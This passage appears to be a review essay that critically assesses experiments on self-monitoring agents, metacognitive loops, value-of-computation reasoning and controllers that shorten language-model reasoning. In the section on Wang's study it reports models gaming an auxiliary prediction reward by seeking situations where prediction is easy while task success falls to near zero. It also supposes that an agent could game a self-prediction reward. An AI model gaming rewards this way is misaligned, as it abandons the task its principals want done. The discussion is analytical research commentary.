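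The photograph task in Farrell and colleagues' experiments was a better opportunity to detect improved control. The schema's mask changes which parts of an image reach the classifier, so better control of attention could have raised accuracy. The schema produced no detectable gain in accuracy, but the test could have missed a moderate one, and telling golf balls from garbage trucks may not require careful attention.

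Deleting the predictions after training would show whether a network uses them for control or was lastingly changed by learning to make them. Wilterson and Graziano's agents played far worse when their display went blank, so they had been using it. Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers would give the same answers without their extra outputs, because no other part of the network uses them. Removing the attention predictions from Farrell and colleagues' networks wouldn't change their behaviour either, because the mask doesn't use those predictions. The recurrent module may still hold a self-model that controls attention, but Farrell and colleagues did not test this by disabling or altering the module.

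## Monitoring signals placed beside the decision or on its path

An accurate self-model is no use to an agent whose decisions don't depend on it. The designers of one early self-monitoring agent avoided this problem by writing the rule that determined how it acted on its monitoring signals. When an agent has to learn how to act on the signals, training may instead teach it to ignore them.

### The metacognitive loop

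Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, wanted agents to cope with unexpected changes in their surroundings. In their loop, the agent notes that something has violated its expectations, assesses the problem and guides a response to it. They argued that an agent can monitor its own performance with fewer resources than it needs to monitor the world, because the world is vast and a few numbers can describe the agent's performance.

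They tested the loop on a Q-learner in an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The learner stored its estimates in a table rather than a network and chose 5% of its actions at random to explore. After 10,000 actions, the researchers changed the rewards, for example by swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10, and the learner took another 10,000 actions. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance as a fraction of the best possible average reward.

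A standard Q-learner adapts to changes, but more slowly when they are large. If it has learned to avoid a corner with a penalty, it finds only by accident that the corner now holds a reward. The simplest monitoring loop discarded everything the learner had learned after three unexpected rewards in a row. A more sensitive loop also reacted when rewards took three times as long as expected to arrive, or when the average reward fell to 85% of its expected level. The most sophisticated loop scored each surprise by its seriousness. It restarted learning from scratch if three surprises added up to more than seven points, and otherwise raised exploration in proportion to the total.

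| Loop | Response to three surprises | Performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.530 |
| Simple | Start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive | Start again | 0.546 |
| Sensitive | Explore 80% of the time for 2,000 actions | 0.510 |
| Sensitive | Explore 80% of the time, falling to 5% over 2,000 actions | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated | Depends on how serious the surprises are | 0.567 |

The best loop improved performance by about 7%. But two of the learners that could detect changes did worse overall than the standard learner, which couldn't, because they lost more by exploring than they gained from it within 10,000 actions. Over the last 2,000 actions, these two scored 0.70 and 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the standard learner, so they would probably have done better overall if the world had stayed the same for longer.

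False alarms are costly too. Anderson and colleagues express the condition for a loop to improve performance as

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real changes it detects, V is the average gain from responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average cost of an unnecessary response. The simple loop failed this test when the change was small. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 hardly affected the best policy, so starting again wasted what the learner knew.

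The experiment had no comparison learner that explored more, or restarted, at arbitrary times, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from noticing the change and how much from the extra exploration.

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, built a modern version for an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation. In their experiments, the loop cut the agent's learning rate by 15% whenever its total reward dropped by more than a set fraction between updates. They disrupted training by randomly reversing the direction of the learning signal, starting from 23 saved copies of the agent. The agent with the loop finished with a higher reward in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. Even if the loop had no effect, it would finish with a higher reward in 13 or more of 23 cases about a third of the time, so this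 is very weak evidence that the loop helps.

The self-model in both loops consists only of expectations about performance, but the loops' signals always have an effect because a fixed rule acts on them.

### A self-model that the agent's actions bypass

An auxiliary loss can train an agent to monitor itself without giving the monitoring any control over the agent's actions. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, deliberately built such an agent. It moves around a small grid, sees a noisy cue and reports which of two types the cue was. On half of the trials, it also states its confidence that it was right. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, and the agent gains a point if it was right and loses one if it was wrong. With lower confidence, it neither gains nor loses a point.

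A self-model compresses the agent's memory, the contents of its shared workspace and its planned action into a small summary. An auxiliary loss trains the agent to predict from this summary whether its answer will be right. The confidence score depends only on the summary, while the part of the network that chooses actions reads the workspace directly.

Phua measured the agents' confidence scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. Over 20 seeds, the average AUROC was 0.92 with the self-model and exactly 0.50 after Phua removed it from the same trained agents. Their accuracy barely changed, falling from 88.5% to 88.2%.

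The self-model was therefore accurate, but the wiring prevented it from affecting the answers. It could still improve the bets, but only slightly. An agent that is right 88% of the time earns an average of 0.76 points by always betting (0.88 − 0.12). If it knew exactly when it was wrong, it would skip the losing bets and earn 0.88. A self-model can greatly improve one decision without affecting another, and how much it helps depends on how many mistakes there are to avoid.

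Another of Phua's experiments shows that a self-model can easily be credited with a benefit it didn't produce. Agents had to remember two cues while random noise disturbed their workspace. Without a self-model, their accuracy fell to 75% when the noise was about 4% as large as the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 75% even when the noise was half as large. But they were just as robust when the self-model was switched off and their actions depended directly on the workspace, so the advantage must have come from some other difference between the two groups' design or training.

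### Three self-monitoring modules

Phua specified which decisions could use the self-model, whereas Xie gave an agent monitoring signals and tested whether it learned to use them. The agent looks for food and avoids predators in a one-dimensional world whose ends join up. In a second version, conditions change over time.

The agent's network has three recurrent levels that work at different speeds, with time constants from about 5 for the fastest to about 100 for the slowest. In the simplest network of this kind, the fastest level would move a fifth of the way towards its new state in one step and the slowest a hundredth, so the slowest would keep information for much longer.

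Xie added three modules to this network:

- The metacognition module produces a confidence score, a surprise signal and a set of weights that divide attention among the three levels.
- The temporal self-model predicts the network's own hidden state five steps ahead.
- The duration module estimates how long time "feels" to the agent and uses this to adjust the discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

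In the first design, the modules learned from auxiliary losses, and the agent received their outputs along with its observations. Xie calls these modules add-ons because the agent could choose its actions without them.

Xie compared this agent with three others: one without any self-monitoring, a larger one without modules, and one with random auxiliary losses. The last comparison tests whether any extra training target would help. The main measure was the number of food items eaten divided by the number of deaths throughout training, so it reflects how fast an agent learned as well as how good it became.

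After 10,000 steps in the fixed world, the average ratio over 20 seeds was 0.75 with the add-on modules and 0.74 without self-monitoring. The larger agent scored 0.86, and the one with random auxiliary losses scored 0.85. None of these differences was statistically significant. The modules also brought no significant benefit in the changing world or with longer training.

### Why the modules had no effect

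Xie found that most of the modules' outputs hardly varied. In one run that Xie examined closely, the confidence score averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Across all 20 runs, the typical standard deviation was 0.0024. The attention weights were almost as constant and didn't change when the agent died or found food. Surprise rose to a plateau within about 200 steps and stayed there, even when the agent died.

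Felt duration varied more, from 0.73 to 0.91, but had almost no effect on the discount factor. The reported figures fit the relation

γ = 0.99 + 0.001 × (1 − d)

where d is felt duration. Over the whole range of d, γ moves only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. A reward 100 steps away would then count for 36.9% of its value at one extreme and 37.6% at the other. Even a perfect sense of duration could hardly have changed what this agent learned.

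Xie then altered the signals to see whether the agent's choices would shift, and measured the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π′(a)]

where π(a) is the original probability of action a and π′(a) is the new one. It is zero if nothing changes. Changing confidence by 0.5, around 200 times its usual standard deviation, gave an average divergence below 0.00001. For an agent choosing between two equally likely actions, that would mean a shift from 50% to at most about 50.2%.

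The temporal self-model's prediction errors fell during training, and it predicted the slow levels more accurately than the fast ones, as expected. A falling auxiliary loss shows that a module has learned its own task, but not that the agent has learned to use the module's output.

Xie explains this partly by the redundancy objection from control theory, since the modules computed their outputs from hidden states the agent already had. The problem may also have reinforced itself. A policy can't learn to respond to a signal that never varies, and if the policy doesn't respond, training on the main task doesn't push the module to vary the signal.

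Training the modules may still have harmed the agent. Xie suggests that the auxiliary losses adjusted the shared connections to improve self-prediction, which made the agent worse at choosing good actions.

### Putting the signals on the path

Xie then rebuilt the agent so that its decisions would depend on the signals.

In the re-routed agent, the confidence score controlled exploration by scaling the small training bonus that many reinforcement learners get for keeping the entropy of their choices high. Surprise triggered broadcasts through a workspace that the three levels shared, so the levels needed the surprise signal to exchange information. The temporal self-model's predictions went directly into the part of the network that chooses actions, along with the current hidden state.

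The table gives the average food-to-death ratio for each agent. Xie developed the re-routed design after the first results and did not test it for 10,000 steps in the fixed world.

| Agent | Fixed world, 10,000 steps | Fixed world, 50,000 steps | Changing world, 10,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Re-routed modules | – | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
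| No self-monitoring | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Larger, no modules | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Random auxiliary losses | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

In Xie's main comparison, shown in the last column, the re-routed agent beat the add-on agent by 0.18 (effect size 0.62) and did better on 13 of the 20 seeds. The difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

The re-routed agent did hardly any better than the agent without self-monitoring (effect size 0.15, p = 0.67), scoring higher on 11 of the 20 seeds. The larger agent without modules had the highest average of all, but its lead over the re-routed agent could also easily be due to chance (d = 0.27, p = 0.40). Twenty seeds are too few to rank these three agents.

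Re-routing may therefore have repaired damage that the add-on modules caused. Xie favours this interpretation, but the evidence for the damage is also weak. In the changing world, the add-on agent scored 0.13 less than the agent without self-monitoring after 50,000 steps (d = 0.49, p = 0.14), and in the fixed world the two were almost equal. The add-on agent may instead have had unlucky runs in the condition where re-routing seemed to help most.

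The difference between the larger agent and the add-on agent is statistically the clearest in that column, with a p-value of about 0.01 from an ordinary t-test on the reported averages and spreads. But five agents make ten pairs, so chance could produce at least one result this strong up to about 10% of the time.

In the fixed world, the re-routed agent had the highest average score after 50,000 steps. But its lead of 0.18 over the agent without self-monitoring was only about a fifth of the standard deviation across runs, which ranged from 0.76 to 1.02.

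### Which connection mattered

Xie also tested each new connection on its own for 50,000 steps in the changing world. The agent scored 1.04 with only the self-predictions connected to its choice of action, 0.96 with only confidence controlling exploration, and 0.94 with only surprise triggering broadcasts. Xie concludes that the self-predictions contributed most.

The signals may have helped for reasons unrelated to their content. Connecting them doubles the number of inputs to the part of the network that chooses actions, which gives it more parameters. Xie acknowledges this and suggests feeding in the same number of random values instead. The gap between the best and worst of the three versions is also small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Even the best version did no better than the agent without self-monitoring, which scored 1.03.

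Connecting a signal to the decision also doesn't guarantee that its content matters. If the confidence score stayed close to 0.47 after re-routing, multiplying the exploration bonus by it would be like choosing a smaller fixed bonus. This might help or harm the agent, but it wouldn't involve any self-knowledge. Replacing each signal with its own average would test this, because the agent should get worse only if it had been using the signal's variations.

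The three levels may have needed little coordination. When Xie gave them all the same time constant of 30, the agent scored 0.87 after 10,000 steps in the fixed world, slightly more than the 0.75 it scored when their time constants differed. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that the agent needed separate timescales, or therefore a module to divide attention among them.

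### The two-dimensional world

Self-monitoring should help most when an agent can see little of its surroundings, because it must then rely more on its internal state. Xie therefore also tested the add-on modules in a two-dimensional world that was only partly visible to the agent, but no agent learned to survive there within 10,000 steps. The agent with the modules averaged 0.041 food items per death, and the agent without self-monitoring averaged 0.057.

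Xie reports this as another failure of the modules to help, but the results suggest that they did harm. If each average comes from 20 runs, the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations in favour of the agent without self-monitoring, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005. This is stronger evidence that add-on modules do harm than any result from the one-dimensional world. However, the agents had barely begun to learn, so the modules may only have slowed the earliest stage of training.

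Xie did not test the re-routed design in two dimensions, which leaves out the kind of world where it is most likely to show a benefit, one where the agent sees little but can still learn to survive. Xie also notes that the agents were small, training was short, and the test of whether the agents used their signals changed each signal by only one fixed amount.

### Using a self-model or ignoring it

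Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, made a cleaner comparison between using a self-model and ignoring it. The self-model predicts how much a network's performance will suffer if some of its components are switched off. The system switched off each of 24 components individually, then 56 pairs, and learned from the results to predict the damage from pairs it had not tried.

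It then had to choose which of six untried pairs to switch off, with the aim of doing the least damage. Tomaszewski scored each choice by its regret,

R = (C − C_best) / (C_worst − C_best)

where C is the damage from the chosen pair, and C_best and C_worst are the damage from the best and worst pairs available. The best choice scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

One version of the system chose the pair with the lowest predicted damage. Another had the same trained self-model but ignored it and chose at random. Over 30 seeds, average regret was 0.261 when the system used its self-model and 0.383 when it ignored it (p = 0.0002). Nothing else differed between the two versions, so using the predictions must have caused the lower regret.

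Random choice is a weak baseline, however. A third version recorded how much damage each component had caused on its own and added the two figures for each pair. Its regret was 0.286, slightly higher than the self-model's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). As with Xie's agents, the system did better when it used its self-model than when it didn't, but not clearly better than with a simpler method.

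The average hides large differences between kinds of choice:

| Kind of choice | Regret with the learned self-model | Regret with simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairs back each other up | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| Some pairs work only in combination | 0.561 | 0.522 |

If two components back each other up, losing either one does little harm but losing both does a lot. Simply adding the individual harms misses this, whereas the learned self-model had picked it up from other pairs. For ordinary pairs, the harms add up, and the learned self-model only introduced errors. The simple rule also depends on the system's record of its own components, so Tomaszewski's comparison is between two kinds of self-knowledge. The more elaborate kind helped only when the components interacted in a way it had learned.

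### A constant signal that helps

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) reports much larger benefits from a signal on the decision's path. Its Q-learner looks for food in a seven-by-seven grid. In the harder version, the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The agent infers a hidden "pain" state from whether its recent experiences were good or bad, and training subtracts this estimate from its reward. Pain has a normal version and a "chronic" version, which is based on a model of chronic pain in people.

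When rewarded only for food, the agent without pain spent an average of 1,587 of its 5,000 steps on the food, compared with 3,102 for the agent with normal pain and 4,143 for the agent with chronic pain. Each average covers 300 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Petrowski and Gašić conclude that the agent performs better when it models its own aversive state.

But the published settings show that the chronic version doesn't track the agent's state at all. In that version, bad experiences have a probability of 60% whether or not the agent is in pain, so an experience gives no evidence either way. The estimated probability of pain, b, then changes only according to the fixed odds of entering or leaving the pain state:

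b′ = 0.8b + 0.7(1 − b) = 0.7 + 0.1b

This settles at 0.778, and the agent starts at 0.777. Its "pain" is therefore a constant penalty at every step, whatever happens to it.

Even the normal version is almost constant in this comparison. An experience counts as bad only if the agent's immediate reward, before the pain term, is below zero. That never happens when the agent is rewarded only for food, so the estimate falls to about 0.05 within a few steps and stays there.

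A constant penalty can help a Q-learner explore in two ways, neither of which requires the agent to know anything about itself. If its estimates start at zero, as they usually do, every action it tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. The penalty also lowers the value of a corner where food used to be, which encourages the agent to leave.

Normal pain does vary when the reward also depends on the agent's expectations. Even then, the agent with constant pain did better when the food moved, spending 4,215 steps on it, compared with 3,814 for the agent with varying pain. With fixed food, varying pain did slightly better in some versions, by at most about ten steps out of 2,500. Petrowski and Gašić also searched for the best settings for each kind of agent, and the agents with pain had one more setting to adjust. Comparing each agent with one that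 received a constant penalty of the best size would show whether the changing estimate of pain adds anything.

### Larger agents and a signal that backfired

The agents in these experiments are tiny by current standards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied where to introduce a training signal in language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The signal concerned the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. During tasks such as simulated household chores, the model predicted what it would observe next, and a program checked the prediction.

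In one design, more accurate predictions earned the model a small extra reward. The training method compared each attempt with others in the same group:

A = (R − R̄) / (σ + ε)

Here R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of rewards within the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, so the rewards differ only in the term λs, where s is the prediction score and λ is the weight of the extra reward. Then R − R̄ and σ are both proportional to λ, which cancels out. Even if the extra reward is meant to be small, it becomes the main thing the model learns from.

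On the household tasks, models trained this way predicted almost perfectly but had a success rate close to zero. They had found situations where little happened and prediction was easy. Making the extra reward ten times smaller didn't help, but removing the division by σ restored performance to the level of a model without the extra reward.

Wang also used the predictions as an auxiliary loss instead of a reward. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this didn't hurt performance on the household tasks, but any benefit didn't depend on the predictions being right. With one seed, the model succeeded on 68.6% of tasks after training on the true observations and on an average of 78.8% after training on shuffled or random ones. With another seed, it succeeded on 57.9% after training on the true observations and 67.9% after training on meaningless targets. The extra training itself seems to have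 helped, much as shuffled targets preserved most of the early benefit in Lin's language model.

Rewarding an agent for predicting itself could backfire in the same way, because the agent could earn the reward by repeating one action whatever the task required.

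## Deciding when more thinking is worth its cost

Acting on a self-model can leave an agent worse off, as it did for two of Anderson and colleagues' learners. Extra thinking can too, because each step takes time and computing power, and many steps don't change the decision. An agent that controls its own thinking therefore needs a way to estimate the value of the next step.

### The value of a computation

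*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) proposed that a program should choose its search steps the way it chooses its actions in the world, by their expected benefit. Researchers call this approach rational metareasoning. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good had already suggested using it to control chess programs, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012).

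The central quantity is the value of computation. For a single computation c, it is

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

where E is the average over the results that c might have.

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 0.6, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Without more thought it should choose A, since B is worth 0.5 on average. A computation that uses resources worth 0.05 would reveal whether B is worth 0 or 1. Half of the time the agent would learn that B is worth 1 and choose it, and otherwise it would keep A. Its choice would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average, so the value of the computation is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15.

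This calculation depends on a fact about the agent itself, namely how reliable its computation is. Suppose the agent believes the computation is always right when it is no better than a coin toss. The agent loses 0.05 by running it, and half of the time the result makes the agent switch to B, which is still worth only 0.5 on average. It ends up with 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.50, which is 0.10 less than if it had chosen A at once. Half of this loss comes from running the computation and half from trusting its worthless result. Conversely, an agent that mistakes a perfect computation for a coin toss misses out on a gain of 0.15.

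More generally, if the computation is right with probability r, an agent that trusts it gains 0.5r − 0.35. The gain is positive when r is above 0.7, so the agent only needs to know whether its computation is more than 70% reliable. If it estimates 80% when the truth is 95%, it makes the same choices as an agent with perfect self-knowledge. Better self-knowledge helps here only when it changes whether the agent thinks or what it does with the result.

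### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the example it takes one line of arithmetic, but in a real problem it may take longer than the step being considered. The agent could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate would also take effort, and so on without end. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) notes that people stop at some level in daily life, and examines what makes it rational to stop there.

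*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two standard responses from philosophers. One weakens the standards of rationality for agents with limited resources. The other judges an action by whether the deliberation behind it was rational, rather than whether the action was the best one available. Engineers often do something close to the second, judging a whole procedure by its average performance, including the time it uses.

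A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last, as the formula above does. This avoids having to plan a whole sequence of computations, but it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the computation in the example gives a reading of B that is right 60% of the time, and each reading subtracts 0.005 from the agent's expected worth. One favourable reading raises B's expected worth from 0.5 to 0.6, which only equals A's, so a single reading can never improve the decision. An agent that looks one step ahead would therefore take none. But two favourable readings, which occur 26% of the time, raise B's expected worth to about 0.69. A plan to take two readings therefore adds about 0.024 to the agent's expected worth, more than the 0.01 that the readings subtract.

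Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too soon but never too late, because whenever it recommends another computation, an optimal agent would also continue. They also prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about B is worth 0.2, so if each reading costs 0.005, an optimal agent takes at most 40 readings on average. In some problems, a single run has no limit, and an optimal agent has a very small chance of thinking for arbitrarily long.

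### Fewer positions in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested the one-step rule on Othello. Game programs search a tree of possible moves and replies and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The standard method, alpha-beta search, looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that can't affect the choice of move. Russell and Wefald's program instead examined whatever had the highest estimated value of computation, and moved when nothing more was worth examining. They showed that the one-step assumption is wrong in general, but their program still soundly beat alpha-beta search while expanding significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula.

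*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from about 1990, describes an improved version. Against alpha-beta search to a depth of six, it won six games and lost two, and it examined about 76,000 positions while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Against a search to a depth of two, each program won eight games, and the improved version examined about a fifth as many positions.

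If the players were equally good, a given side would win at least six of eight games about 14% of the time, so the score is weak evidence of better play. The sixty-fold reduction is much less likely to be luck, but the counts exclude the work of choosing which positions to examine. Russell reduced that work by tabulating some functions in advance and approximating others, but did not report how long each program took.

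To estimate the value of a search step, the program had to predict how much its own evaluation of a position might change if it searched further. It based these predictions on statistics from Othello. This is a predictive self-model, though a very narrow one that the designers supplied.

### Learning which computations to run

An agent can also limit the regress by doing the computationally demanding metareasoning in advance. It can practise on many problems to learn a rule for choosing computations, then apply that rule quickly. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) does this by treating thinking as a game. The state of the game is what the agent currently believes, each move is either a computation or the decision to stop, and the score is the value of the final choice minus a penalty for all the thinking.

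The benefit of further thinking must lie between the gain from one more step and the gain from knowing everything, both of which are easier to calculate. The rule therefore estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of these two gains and the gain from knowing all the facts relevant to that computation, minus a weighted cost. Training is quick because it only has to find a few weights.

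In one test, an agent could run up to 24 simulations before choosing among two to five options with unknown chances of success. The learned rule scored an average of 0.6535 after deductions for simulations, or 99.1% of the best possible 0.6596. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and an agent that always ran every simulation scored 0.20. A standard deep Q-network, which had to learn the task without these ready-made quantities, scored 0.58 even after more than 200,000 practice rounds.

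Callaway and colleagues also accounted for the time metareasoning takes, in an imaginary emergency where a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The manager can simulate the tornado's effect on one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took about three milliseconds at most. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, metareasoning used up the time of at most one simulation and led to better decisions than dividing simulations evenly among cities. That even split is easy to beat because it ignores what earlier simulations found, and the calculation leaves out training time. Still, the result shows that metareasoning is most likely to be worthwhile when the computations it selects take much longer than selecting them.

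The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs. Callaway and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that agents learn such a model. Their results show how well an agent can allocate its thinking if it already has an exact model, but not how it would learn one.

### A model of thinking or a rule for stopping

An agent can learn directly when to stop computing, so it may not need to estimate the value of a computation. An early example is adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016 for recurrent networks. The network can update its hidden state several times before it moves on to the next input. After each update it produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops when the scores add up to almost 1. Training penalises the number of updates, so the network learns to use more of them only where they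 reduce its errors.

PonderNet, a 2021 design from DeepMind, treats each halting score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. With a constant score of 0.2, for example, the chance of stopping at the third step is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. Training weights the error at each step by the chance of stopping there, and also pushes the distribution of stopping times towards a preset one.

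A halting score may reflect how far the network has got without representing what another step would achieve. This matters when conditions change. In the example with options A and B, suppose that the penalty for the computation rises from 0.05 to 0.25. An agent that knows the computation's expected benefit (0.2) can subtract the new penalty and stop computing immediately. An agent that has only learned to compute whenever two options look close will carry on and lose 0.05 each time, until it has had more training. It could avoid this if it had trained with varying penalties and received the current one as an input. However, training on results can correct a stopping rule without anyone having to specify a model of the agent's thinking.

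Language models have made the question more pressing, because many of them now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This is a form of test-time computation, the computation that a trained model spends while answering. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. As Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe it, the reward for a chain of reasoning z is

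R = log p(correct answer with z) − log p(correct answer without z) − γ × length of z

where γ is the price of one token. Suppose the price is 0.001 and the reasoning is 500 tokens long, so that it costs 0.5. If it raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, its benefit is log 4, or about 1.39, and it is well worth the cost. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, the benefit is only about 0.05. Models trained this way learned to write shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

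In this method, the training program calculates the value of the reasoning after the model has written it. The model only has to learn habits that earn a high reward. It might learn to predict how much its reasoning will help, or it might simply recognise the kinds of problem where long answers have earned a high reward before.

### A controller that reads another model's reasoning

In September 2026, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, gave the job of stopping to a separate model. A controller with 4 billion parameters reads the text that a larger "reasoner" writes while it works on a problem. The reasoner is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. It writes its first step without interference, and after that the controller can act whenever a sentence ends a paragraph. It has four options:

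- Continue leaves the reasoner alone.
- Fast-think adds a line that asks for only the essential derivation, without repetition.
- Skip-think adds a line that asks for the minimum necessary reasoning.
- Stop-think adds a line stating that the reasoning is sufficient and asking for the conclusion.

The controller learned by reinforcement learning on 7,500 maths problems, paired with a reasoner of 7 billion parameters. For each problem it made eight attempts, each of which earned

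R = 1 + 0.5e if the answer was right, and R = −1 if it was wrong

where e compares the attempt's length, L, with the lengths of the other correct attempts:

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

If three correct attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they would receive rewards of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Wrong attempts receive the same reward whatever their length, so there is no incentive to be brief when every attempt in a group fails. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average but doesn't divide the difference by the spread of rewards. That division allowed a small extra reward to dominate in Wang's experiments.

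Wen and colleagues intended this reward to shorten reasoning without sacrificing correctness, but it can favour a less accurate controller. A controller that was always right but never earned any bonus would average 1, while one that was right only 85% of the time but earned the full bonus whenever it was right would average 0.85 × 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.125. When they doubled the weight of the bonus in their own tests, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 74.7% to 59.0% on another competition, the AMC.

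With the original weight, the controller raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and cut the amount of text by 53.3%. It also worked on reasoners it had not trained with. On a 32-billion-parameter one, it cut the text by 45.6%, while average accuracy barely changed, at 62.1% compared with 62.3% without the controller.

The accuracy figures are less certain than the savings. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 questions. With the controller, the larger reasoner got one fewer right, which accounts for the entire drop in its average. The smaller reasoner got two more right, improving from 50.0% to 56.7%. Wen and colleagues also tried eight other versions of the controller with the smaller reasoner, changing the reward, the timing, the options or the controller's size. All eight scored between 22.7% and 44.0% on AIME, well below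 the reasoner on its own, so the final version's gain there may be partly luck.

The smaller reasoner gained most on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy rose from 32.8% to 42.4%. Much of this gain did not require a trained controller. Wen and colleagues also used five general-purpose language models as controllers without training them for the task, and four raised accuracy by five to eight points. Cutting this reasoner's long answers short seems to help on such questions even if the controller has little skill.

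The controller's skill mattered more on MATH-500, where all five untrained models reduced accuracy when used as controllers. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters, so size and general ability aren't enough. MetaCtrl's controller mainly had to learn to intervene less. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "fast-think" 86.9% of the time and "continue" 0.6% of the time before training. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2% of the time.

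These results suggest that the controller learned something about when to choose each option, but they don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of how often it chose each one. Comparing it with a controller that picked among the four options at random, in the same proportions, would show how much of the result depends on reading the reasoner's text.

### Does the saving include the controller?

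A controller is useful only if it saves more computation than it uses. The training reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so it did not directly penalise long controller outputs. However, the lengths Wen and colleagues report include tokens from both models, and the controller outputs only one short line at a time.

Token counts still leave out the controller's work in reading the reasoner's output, but timings include it. Wen and colleagues ran both models on one graphics processor and timed the whole process for two reasoners on three sets of questions. Average times fell by 49.5% to 73.3%. On GPQA Diamond, an 8-billion-parameter reasoner took 22 seconds per question instead of 81.

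The controller therefore saves more time than it takes to run, at least on the two reasoners timed. It needs extra memory, and the timings exclude training. Training time matters less the more often people use the controller, and one controller can serve several reasoners.

### Does the model have to be of oneself?

The controller's transfer to other reasoners counts against the idea that good control requires self-knowledge. The controller learned from one reasoner's text and then improved others without further training. It raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 71.0% to 74.1% while shortening its text by 53.7%. It also worked with a reasoner built on Llama, a different family of models. What it learned therefore can't depend much on the original reasoner's peculiarities. It may have learned to recognise finished, repetitive or unfinished reasoning,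 as an experienced teacher can tell when a student has solved a problem and is only rechecking it.

The controller has only the information an outsider could read, even if we count it and the reasoner as a single agent that monitors its own thinking. The controller has no access to the reasoner's hidden states and no record of how often the reasoner succeeds.

Wen and colleagues argue that the controller nevertheless adapts to each reasoner. It chose "continue" between 61.9% and 86.8% of the time, depending on the reasoner and the questions, and it didn't consistently intervene more or less with larger reasoners. The controller could be adapting to each reasoner's abilities, or just responding to differences in how the reasoners write. Training a separate controller for each reasoner would help settle this. If those controllers did clearly better than the transferred one, knowledge of a particular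 reasoner would have some value of its own.

The set of options also limits what the experiment can show about self-regulation. Three of the four options shorten the reasoning and the other leaves it alone, so the controller can't make the reasoner try a different approach. It also can't act until after the first step. Oh and Gobet argue that monitoring is most needed at the beginning, and cite a finding that models lose nearly 20% of their performance when they start with a poor approach, because they rarely recover. They propose that a model should assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it writes anything, but they haven't tested this.

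### Models that set their own effort

Other methods have the reasoner regulate itself. D-Prompt adds a reminder to judge how difficult a problem is and adjust the length of the answer. TH2T trains the reasoner further to recognise difficulty and redundant reasoning. Wen and colleagues compare these methods with MetaCtrl and ACTS, which also has a separate controller but needs a token budget set in advance. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

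| Method | What regulates the reasoning | Accuracy | Reduction in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Nothing | 53.3% | – |
| D-Prompt | The reasoner, after a reminder | 52.0% | 4.6% |
| TH2T | The reasoner, after extra training | 54.5% | 32.6% |
| ACTS | A separate controller with a budget | 52.3% | 21.8% |
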